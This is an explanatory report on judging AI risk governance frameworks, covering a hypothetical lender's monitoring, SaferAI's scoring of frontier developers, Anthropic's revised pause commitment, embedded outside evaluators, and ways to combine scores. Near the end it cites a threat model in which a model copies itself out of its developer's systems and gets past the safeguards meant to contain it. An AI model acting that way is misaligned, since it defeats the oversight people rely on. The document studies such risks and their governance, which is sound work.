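Checking only refusals helps far more. The lender refuses 8,000 people a year, and all the wrong refusals are among them, so the checks need to detect a rise in the share of wrong refusals from 2.5% to 4%. Complaints need no extra checks, but their value depends on how many wrongly refused people complain successfully, which was only 2 of 200 in the earlier example.

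| Method | Checks needed | Time to detect the rise | Additional people wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random applications | 5,050 | 12.6 months | 126 |
| Random refusals | 990 | 2.5 months | 25 |
| Complaints, if 1 in 100 wrongly refused people succeeds | None | 12.7 years | About 1,500 |
| Appeals, if 1 in 5 succeeds | None | 7.6 months | 76 |

An easy appeal process is therefore useful for monitoring as well as fair to applicants. But people with time and confidence appeal more often than others, and a news story about the lender could double the number of appeals without any change in the model. Checking only refusals also misses loans that the model should have refused and that leave borrowers in debt, so the lender should keep checking a few approvals.

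If each check takes 24 minutes, 400 checks a month take 160 hours. The lender refuses only about 667 people a month, so with another 107 hours a month it could check every refusal and correct the mistakes as well as count them.

An average can also hide a large rise in one group. Suppose seasonal workers make up 5% of applicants and receive all 120 of the additional wrong refusals each year. Their wrong refusal rate would rise from 0.5% to 6.5%. If staff checked 50 seasonal workers' applications and treated two or more wrong refusals as an alarm, they would have about an 84% chance of noticing the rise. But someone first has to think to check seasonal workers, just as someone in Amsterdam had to think to check parents. Testing every group the lender can think of would produce false alarms, because with 20 groups and a 5% false alarm rate for each, one group on average would look worse by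 chance.

### What 12 AI developers promise

Frontier safety frameworks are useful for studying whether organisations keep burdensome commitments, because developers publish the frameworks and revise them often. SaferAI's December 2025 assessment used 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm, detailed commitments score well, and phrases such as "we may consider" score badly.

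Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 54%. The gap differs by area:

| Area | Median | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
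| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

SaferAI suggests that companies could borrow good governance from older industries but haven't, while good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. The benchmark is demanding, and SaferAI calls it aspirational. The comparison with peers is harder to dismiss, since each of the commitments behind the 54% is one that at least one company has already made. However, companies outside the five leading developers scored best on 16 of the 65 criteria, and a company whose models are far from dangerous can promise a lot without giving up much.

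The companies do especially badly on unknown kinds of risk. Nine score 0% for committing to look for them when testing their models, and the other three score at most 10%. An earlier OpenAI framework included a workstream for finding new categories of risk, so at least one company once considered such a commitment practical.

All 12 companies also score below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would tolerate. No company sets a limit that combines severity and probability, so an outsider can't work out whether a release exceeded the risk the company would accept.

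Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both made some commitments weaker or vaguer:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside teams test the safeguards | Outside teams may receive unredacted versions of publications |
| xAI | Notifies law enforcement immediately | May notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for faster AI research, with twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
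| Google DeepMind | Names three councils that oversee risk | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

SaferAI found no clear justification for these changes. They may affect only what the companies publish, not how strict they are internally. But the timing of another change at xAI looks bad. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the following month, left out the thresholds.

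SaferAI rates companies' written frameworks, so its scores don't show whether companies follow them. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. A careful company can score badly because its policy is brief, and a company can score well even if its thresholds are too high to be triggered. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gives Meta 5%, while SaferAI gives it 21%. SaferAI's highest score, Anthropic's, is out of date because it is based on a May 2025 policy that the company has since rewritten.

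### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its policy in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which said the company's safety levels "implicitly" required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the pause as covering both development and deployment.

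Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the stricter recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development as needed in two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to building one. It would then need a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
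- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. It would then have to match or exceed their overall reduction of risk.

If competitors are close behind and careless, the company makes no promise to delay. Anthropic considers this situation likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change when it announced the new version. Its tests were more ambiguous than it expected. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company also said that governments had acted slowly and that some of the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable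 state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. Finally, it argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

The company considered avoiding a rewrite by defining its higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. The new version adds a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. If the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

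In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider AI developers' safety promises worthless. He asks why anyone else should make this commitment if Anthropic can't. SaferAI raises a related concern that when companies' standards depend on their competitors, each company that lowers its standards gives the others a reason to do the same.

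The timing also supports the critics. According to its record of updates, Anthropic said on 10 February that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of the policy's thresholds for AI research, and it replaced the policy two weeks later.

Some of Anthropic's reasons reflect experience. In 2023 it hoped that clear test results would persuade governments to act, and by 2026 it had evidence that this wasn't happening. The argument about competitors is less convincing as a lesson from experience, because the company already had competitors when it made the promise. A promise to pause whatever others do matters most when others continue. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a weaker promise the company will keep is better than a strong one it would break under pressure, and that the company at least changed the policy openly.

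### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Version 3.0 includes a threshold for AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that the threshold refers to overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated version of this threshold among the changes since the previous report.

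On 9 November, the company reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

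If the threshold was met under version 3.0, Anthropic planned to carry out ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development, systematically test its models' behaviour, and publish risk reports with outside review. Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself require a pause. The 2025 policy had a similar threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, but it required safeguards at that point and committed the company to pause training if it could not meet them.

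*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's next model on 30 November. He said the delay could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will also wait 14 days before it uses new frontier models to improve future AI, and this wait could get longer.

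The waiting period is more relevant to the threshold than the delayed release is, because AI speeds up AI research inside the company. Under a delayed release, customers could wait six weeks for a model that Anthropic's researchers were already using.

Supporters of the new version can argue that the company used its own judgement to delay when no rule required it to. In April, Anthropic had added a sentence clarifying that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. But the same freedom lets it end a delay whenever it likes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he argues for slowing down enough to proceed safely.

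The delay is also only weak evidence that Anthropic would accept serious costs, because investors welcomed it and might not welcome another. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, and that it was facing mounting criticism from AI safety advocates. Still, some critics had expected even less. A month earlier, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had concluded from the company's first filing that, apart from giving outside evaluators access, it would slow down only if the whole industry did.

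### Telling learning from retreat

Organisations should revise their frameworks as they learn, and sometimes weakening a rule is justified. After Anthropic finished its tests three days late in 2024, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality tests. This is plausible, but a company that just wanted fewer tests could have given the same reason. An outsider could tell the difference by comparing the quality of the tests before and after the change.

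Anthropic already publishes much of what such a comparison needs. It posts most new versions with the changes marked and brief reasons for them, and it keeps an archive of its former safety goals. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 goal to find ways around the company's chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The entry gives the original wording, the target date (1 January 2027), the assessment method and the completion date (6 October 2026). Anthropic judged its own success, but readers can at least see that it didn't lower the goal after setting it.

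The next such test is due by January 15, 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI development by then.

To show what difference a change makes in practice, a company would have to apply the old and new versions to the same decision and publish both results, because a marked-up text shows only how the wording changed. Anthropic could state what its 2025 policy would have required when the company met the threshold in November 2026, and whether it had the necessary safeguards. If both versions lead to the same decision, the critics have less to worry about. If only the old one would have stopped training, the company should explain what it has learned that makes continuing acceptable.

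The hypothetical lender can do the same with numbers. Suppose it has committed in its framework to suspend the scoring model if wrong refusals exceed 0.7%, and its checks now show 0.8%. During a suspension, officers would have to assess all 3,333 applications a month by hand. At 24 minutes per application and 50 euros an hour, this would cost about 67,000 euros a month.

The sales director proposes raising the limit to 1%. The risk team proposes keeping the model but having an officer check every refusal before the letter goes out, which would cost about 13,000 euros a month. Both proposals drop the promise to suspend the model, and the lender could announce either as an "updated suspension rule". But the director's version would allow up to 400 wrong refusals a year, while the risk team's could prevent most of the current 320. The record should therefore include how many people each version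 is expected to harm.

The lender should also decide in advance that when a system prompts a looser limit, that limit can't apply to the system until the internal auditor has reviewed the evidence. The sales director could still argue for 1%, but the scoring model would have to meet the old limit until then.

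## Checking whether practice matches the document

The hypothetical lender could write strict rules for changing its limits and never apply them. To find out whether people follow a framework, an assessor needs evidence from outside the document. That evidence forms a ladder with five steps:

| Step | Convincing evidence | What organisations often offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Published | The current document, with its date and version | An announcement |
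| Known | Staff can say what it requires of them | Attendance at a training course |
| Used | Assessments dated before the decisions they should inform | A manager's word that staff follow the policy |
| Changes decisions | A launch that someone stopped, delayed or altered because of an assessment | The number of completed assessments |
| Reduces harm | Less harm than in a comparable organisation or period without the framework | A low number of recorded incidents |

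An organisation can skip a step. The lender's software can protect applicants by blocking the assistant from changing recorded incomes, even if no loan officer has read the framework. But evidence for one step is weak evidence for the next, and most of the available evidence is about the lower steps. SaferAI's scores, for example, cover only what developers publish, while the Munich poll covers whether people use a method or tool, which 2 of 16 said they did.

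### What companies report about themselves

The largest baseline is *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed senior executives at 1,000 companies in February and March 2024. It scored each company from 0 to 100 on two scales, an organisational one for processes such as risk assessment, training and monitoring, and an operational one for measures applied to AI systems, such as reducing bias or testing resistance to attacks. On the organisational scale, 9% of companies reached the top level, compared with only eight companies (0.8%) on the operational scale. No company reached the top level on both.

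The researchers conclude that companies have formal structures but lag in carrying them out. This is probably right, but their scoring exaggerates the gap. Unfinished organisational processes received partial credit in steps of 25 points, while an operational measure earned 100 points if it was fully in place and 0 otherwise. A company three-quarters of the way through everything could therefore score 75 on the organisational scale and 0 on the operational one. The operational score also counted only measures for risks that the executive had called relevant, so a company could improve its score by recognising fewer risks.

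The sample leaves out companies with annual revenue below about $500 million, and the researchers targeted companies that had identified AI risks or expected regulation. A recruitment firm rewarded people for taking part. Four of the seven authors worked for Accenture, a consultancy that sells advice on AI. Executives may want their company to look good, and many won't know whether a particular team tested its model before launch. These biases probably make practice look better than it was.

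A year later, Gradient Flow ran the 2025 AI Governance Survey, sponsored by Pacific AI, a company that sells AI governance products. The organisers recruited 351 people through newsletters, industry partners and advertising. They analysed the answers of 316 whose organisations were at least evaluating generative AI:

| Practice | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| A policy on permitted uses of AI | 75% |
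| Annual training on safe development and use of AI | 65% |
| A role or office for AI governance | 59% |
| An incident response playbook | 54% |
| Monitoring of AI systems in production | 48% |
| A process for evaluating the risks of AI projects | 45% |
| Tools for reporting AI incidents | 16% |

At least 21% of respondents therefore worked at organisations with a policy but no incident playbook. Only 30% said their development teams had been taught about the NIST framework, the best-known voluntary framework, so many organisations may not have reached even the "known" step with it.

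Gradient Flow warns that yes-or-no questions don't measure how thorough a practice is. A reported playbook could be a tested procedure or a single unread page. The wording of questions also matters. In one question, 65% of respondents reported annual training on safe AI, but in another only 22% reported regular "AI literacy training". Self-reporting can also understate practice. Respondents at large companies reported playbooks less often (51%) than those at medium-sized ones (62%), perhaps because people in a large company don't know what other departments have. Some organisations that don't monitor systems in production may not have any.

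The surveys asked different people different questions, so comparing them can't show whether practice improved between 2024 and 2025.

### US federal agencies

Outsiders can check US federal agencies more easily, because agencies publish inventories of how they use AI. In April 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, directed agencies to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, which is AI that could significantly affect the public. The practices include testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring for harm, staff training, fail-safes and a way to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, a chief AI officer could waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or obstruct critical operations.

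Shortly after the deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compares several answers with the inventories:

| Agency | What it told reporters | What its inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | Its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards | Monitoring protocols were unfinished, as was an independent review |
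| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Entries in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and four others withdrawn from deployment |
| State Department | It had decommissioned nothing | One high-impact use retired after a pilot, and no established appeal process listed for the other two |
| General Services Administration | It had not needed to stop any use | No risk levels, so readers can't tell which uses the rules cover |
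| Energy | No reply | Two deployed uses moved from high-impact to not high-impact |

The four uses that Veterans Affairs withdrew are some of the better evidence that the rules changed decisions, although the inventory doesn't show whether the agency withdrew them because of what an assessment found. The 810 completed fields are weaker evidence because they show only that someone wrote an answer for every requirement, not that the monitoring happened or that anyone acted on it.

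Reclassifying a system removes the duties without adding any protection. Energy may have been right to reclassify the two uses, because both were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which staff could use for harmless office work. An assessor should still ask for the reasons, especially when an agency reclassifies a system just before a deadline.

Waivers were rare, which could mean that agencies complied or that they found other ways around the rules. One of the few in use covered a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though the Energy Department didn't classify the tool as high-impact. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither posted updated inventories nor replied to FedScoop. Homeland Security was operating at limited capacity during a partial government shutdown, but it was also using a high-impact app that identifies people by matching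 photographs. The five departments may have posted their inventories since April.

Inventories are self-reports too and can be wrong, so someone has to compare them with the systems themselves. In December 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that 15 of 20 agencies' inventories contained incomplete or inaccurate data, though that audit predates the current rules.

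### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some AI developers now let outside evaluators see internal evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has done the most work of this kind. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

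Such access let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though so far by a factor of less than 2. The private one expressed more doubt about this, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but the company still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

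The difference matters because a factor of 2 is central to the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in Anthropic's policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public report may therefore have understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research.

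METR also made its own estimate from benchmark scores, training data and interviews between August and October. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase.

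The day after publication, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the project. Earlier that week, Anthropic had told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate concern, since publishing the details could speed up the research that the threshold is about. But the redactions mean the public can't check most of METR's reasoning and has to trust its judgement.

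A company's formal rights over a review don't reliably predict how much it removes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an earlier review of another section of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but redacted nothing. However, that review relied only on the company's internal report, so it also contained less for the company to protect.

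Companies can also reveal departures from their own rules. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in a classifier (a program that screens for dangerous content) used to safeguard against chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the disclosures alarming but considered the report moderately positive overall, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all. If readers judge a company only by the faults it admits, it will have a reason to look less carefully for faults.

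### What OpenAI's assessors may publish

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's and sets out unusually clear terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of Apollo's conditions.

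| | METR's November reports on Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company may have removed | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further limits | The company could decline requests for evidence | What employees say, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No published results on internal-only models |
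| What the evaluator may disclose | Whether its findings depended on redacted information | How redactions affected its conclusions, and any refusal to confirm a statement | Which requests OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction. A developer can use a model in its own research long before customers see it, so problems may appear first during internal use. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press the company to act, but the public will learn only about released models. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, which removes one possible source of influence.

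Critics also object to limits on assessors' access to staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance. Under that rule, an employee who wants to report that colleagues ignore a safeguard may well stay silent. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

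These arrangements are voluntary, but some US states are making parts of them compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report critical incidents within 15 days. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes similar duties in New York from 1 January 2027, with 72 hours to report an incident and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can establish whether a developer followed its framework, which publication alone can't, but a developer could pass the audit and still make a dangerous release if its framework allows one.

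### Whether governance reduces harm

There is very little evidence on whether AI governance reduces harm. No published study appears to compare harm in organisations that follow an AI risk framework with harm in similar organisations that don't. The responses from the simulated lending staff described earlier are a model's guesses about risk reduction, not counts of people harmed.

Comparing recorded incidents could give the wrong answer, because better governance helps an organisation find its mistakes. The hypothetical lender wrongly refuses 200 people a year but learns of only two through complaints. Suppose it starts checking refusals, finds 60 mistakes, and reduces wrongful refusals to 150 a year. It would record 30 times as many incidents while harming 50 fewer people. Organisations may also adopt a framework because they have just had a serious incident, which would make frameworks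 look harmful in a simple comparison.

Serious incidents are too rare for small studies. If 10% of companies had one each year and a framework cut that to 5%, researchers would need about 435 companies with the framework and 435 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in one year. Smaller, more common harms, such as wrong refusals, would be much easier to study, provided someone checks the decisions directly.

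### What happened with surgical checklists

In surgery, researchers have counted deaths before and after hospitals introduced a safety checklist. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) covers its introduction at eight hospitals in eight countries. Ontario later made hospitals report publicly on their use of checklists, and nearly all adopted one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) reports the results at 101 hospitals.

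| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations studied | 7,688 | 215,711 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for deaths runs from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase. A benefit as large as halving deaths is therefore very unlikely there, but the study can't rule out a smaller one that would still save many lives.

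How staff used the checklist probably explains part of the difference. In the eight hospitals, local teams introduced the checklist, and the researchers measured whether staff carried out six safety steps. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. Ontario's hospitals reported very high compliance, but a ticked form doesn't show that the surgical team stopped to talk. The Ontario study also compared only the three months before adoption with the three months after, which may be too short for habits to change.

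Ontario also had less room for improvement, since its death rate before the checklist was already below the eight hospitals' rate afterwards. The early study may have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements could explain part of the fall in deaths, and staff may have taken more care because researchers were watching.

Results from a later programme in South Carolina support the idea that committed use matters. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at the 14 hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme, while they rose from 3.50% to 3.71% at the others. But hospitals that finish a voluntary programme may have been better managed to begin with. A regulator that makes every company complete an AI risk assessment should therefore not expect the results that enthusiastic volunteers get.

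### Auditing the hypothetical lender

Suppose the hypothetical lender's internal auditor randomly chooses 20 of its 60 AI systems. For each, she compares the launch date with the date of the required screening and, if the screening flagged the system, of the full assessment. She then looks for decisions that changed as a result:

| Finding | Systems | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| The policy covers the system | 20 | 100% |
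| Staff completed the required assessment before launch | 13 | 65% |
| The assessment changed a decision | 3 | 15% |

In a survey like Gradient Flow's, the lender could truthfully answer that it has a policy and a process for evaluating risks. But the audit shows that teams launched seven of the 20 sampled systems without completing that process. Because the sample is random, the auditor can be 95% confident that teams launched between 12 and 33 of all 60 systems without completing it.

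The sample has a two-in-three chance of leaving out the credit-scoring model, which can do more harm than most of the others combined. The auditor should therefore examine every system known to be high-risk and randomly sample the rest. She should also find out what the seven late or missing assessments have in common, because the lender has a different problem if all seven belong to one department than if they are spread across the company.

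The three changed decisions are harder to interpret. Perhaps one team delayed a launch, another removed a data source and a third added a human check. These changes are good evidence that assessments can influence decisions if the records show what each team planned beforehand. Without such records, a team could credit the assessment with a change it had already decided to make.

The other ten assessments may have changed nothing because the systems were sound, or because staff filled in the form without thinking. To help find out which, the auditor could give a few of the ten systems to an assessor who hasn't seen the original results. If the second assessor finds serious faults that the first one missed, the low number of changes is a warning sign. Setting a target for changed decisions would only encourage teams to propose bad plans and then correct them.

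To find out whether a change reduces the number of people harmed, which none of these figures measures, the lender could introduce it for some staff before others. In the earlier example, loan officers copied the assistant's reasons into applicants' files, and 1.25% of all files had a wrong reason. The lender could make 60 randomly chosen officers write their own reason first, while the other 60 continue as before. If the change cut the error rate to 0.4%, checking about 1,800 files from each group would probably reveal it, though the lender would need more if a few officers made most of the mistakes. At five minutes a file, this would take 300 hours. The checkers should not know which group a file came from, and they should look for mistakes in the officers' own reasons too.

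## Combining the findings into one judgement

The audit of 20 systems shows how often staff at the hypothetical lender follow its framework, but managers also have to decide whether to keep, change or replace it. The five Munich criteria are not enough for that decision. Other published sets of criteria cover some of what they leave out.

### What other sets of criteria contain

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading frontier safety frameworks from A to F on seven criteria. Two are about effectiveness: whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it (credibility), and whether it allows for surprises and failed safeguards (robustness). Three are about adherence: how hard the commitments are to meet (feasibility), how likely the company is to keep them (compliance), and whether the staff responsible have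 the resources and independence they need (empowerment). The last two, transparency and external scrutiny, are about what outsiders can check.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, also from 2024, sets out nine criteria for the same kind of document. They include a stated level of acceptable risk, safeguards chosen in advance for each risk threshold, and publication of most test results. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 criteria in five categories to assess a country's laws, strategies and guidance together.

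| Question | Munich workshops | Alaga and colleagues | Federation of American Scientists | Prabhakar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the measures reduce risk? | No criterion | Credibility, robustness | Effective safeguards | No criterion for results |
| Will people comply? | No criterion | Compliance, feasibility | Governance that ensures commitments are kept | Enforceability |
| Can the responsible people act? | No criterion | Empowerment | Governance, in part | Institutional capacity and authority |
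| Do affected people have a say? | Representation | No criterion | No criterion | Stakeholder inclusion |
| Can ordinary staff use it? | Balance, transparency | Clear language, as one indicator | No criterion | Clarity, in part |

The Munich set's most serious omission is effectiveness, because a framework can meet all five criteria and still rely on a control that doesn't work. The Federation of American Scientists found an example in OpenAI's first framework, from 2023. One sign of "critical" risk was a model that could copy itself out of the company's systems despite current security. OpenAI promised safeguards to bring such a risk back down to "high", but a model with that ability could also get past the safeguards.

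Alaga and colleagues grade credibility by looking for a clear causal path from each measure to lower risk, and for evidence that the path is real. They give less weight to expert opinion. At the hypothetical lender, making officers write their own reasons should lead directly to fewer wrong reasons on file, which is easy to test. It is much harder to see how annual ethics training for loan officers would reduce wrong refusals by the scoring model.

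The Munich set also has no criteria for compliance or empowerment. Alaga and colleagues judge compliance by whether staff have an incentive to follow the framework and whether someone independent oversees them, and empowerment by whether the product team can interfere. A high grade for feasibility should never make up for a low grade for credibility, because a company can make its commitments easy to meet by promising very little.

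The Munich criteria are more useful for judging whether an ordinary organisation can use a framework. The two sets of criteria from 2024 are for developers with specialist safety staff. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that most AI companies don't need a framework of this kind. It suggested one only for developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold from a US executive order that has since been revoked. A 20-person firm has more use for a document that its staff understand and that suits its work.

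The lender could reasonably score eight criteria: the five Munich criteria, effectiveness, compliance and authority. Only argument supports the three additions, since nobody has shown that a high score on any of these sets of criteria predicts less harm. Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet scored a complete national portfolio, and they say their method measures what a policy provides on paper.

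### Averaging scores or letting the weakest decide

Suppose an assessor scores two frameworks from 0 to 4 on the five Munich criteria. Framework A scores 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0, and framework B scores 3 on all five.

| Rule | Framework A | Framework B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.2 | 3.0 | A |
| Lowest score | 0 | 3 | B |
| Geometric mean (the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together) | 0 | 3.0 | B |

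Methods of combining scores differ in whether a high score can make up for a low one. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways of combining measures of national wellbeing, where the same problem arises. It considers averaging defensible when the things measured are close substitutes, and recommends a rule that limits or rules out compensation when one can't make up for another. In an AI risk governance framework, for example, clearer wording and better training both help staff understand a rule, so more of one can compensate for less of the other, but neither helps if nobody has the authority to switch the system off.

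An average therefore suits decisions in which no single fault is decisive, such as ranking early drafts or tracking progress from year to year. The lowest score is more useful when the lender is deciding whether to rely on a framework for a high-risk system, because one serious gap may be enough to cause harm.

The choice also affects how people read published grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic a C+ overall and OpenAI a C. Both companies' lowest grade is a D+ for existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity such as losing control of AI, so they tie if judged by their weakest category. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded 37 indicators, largely from public documents, and existential safety was the weakest category across the industry. A government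 worried about loss of control should look at the existential safety grade before the overall one.

Using only the lowest score has drawbacks too. A framework with scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1 would tie with one that scores 1 on everything. The lowest score is also more sensitive to scoring mistakes than the average. If each of framework B's five scores has a 10% chance of being one point too low, its lowest score has a 41% chance of dropping to 2, while a single such mistake lowers its average by only 0.2.

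The geometric mean is strict only when a score is zero. If framework A's 0 rises to 1, its geometric mean becomes 3.03 and A again ranks above B. Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness deserves no praise even if it has an A for everything else. In a footnote, they suggest that anyone who wants a single grade could multiply weighted scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance. Multiplying the scores penalizes low ones, but the weights can't affect the ranking, since they multiply every framework's result by the same amount. To make effectiveness count for more, an assessor would have to raise its score to a power.

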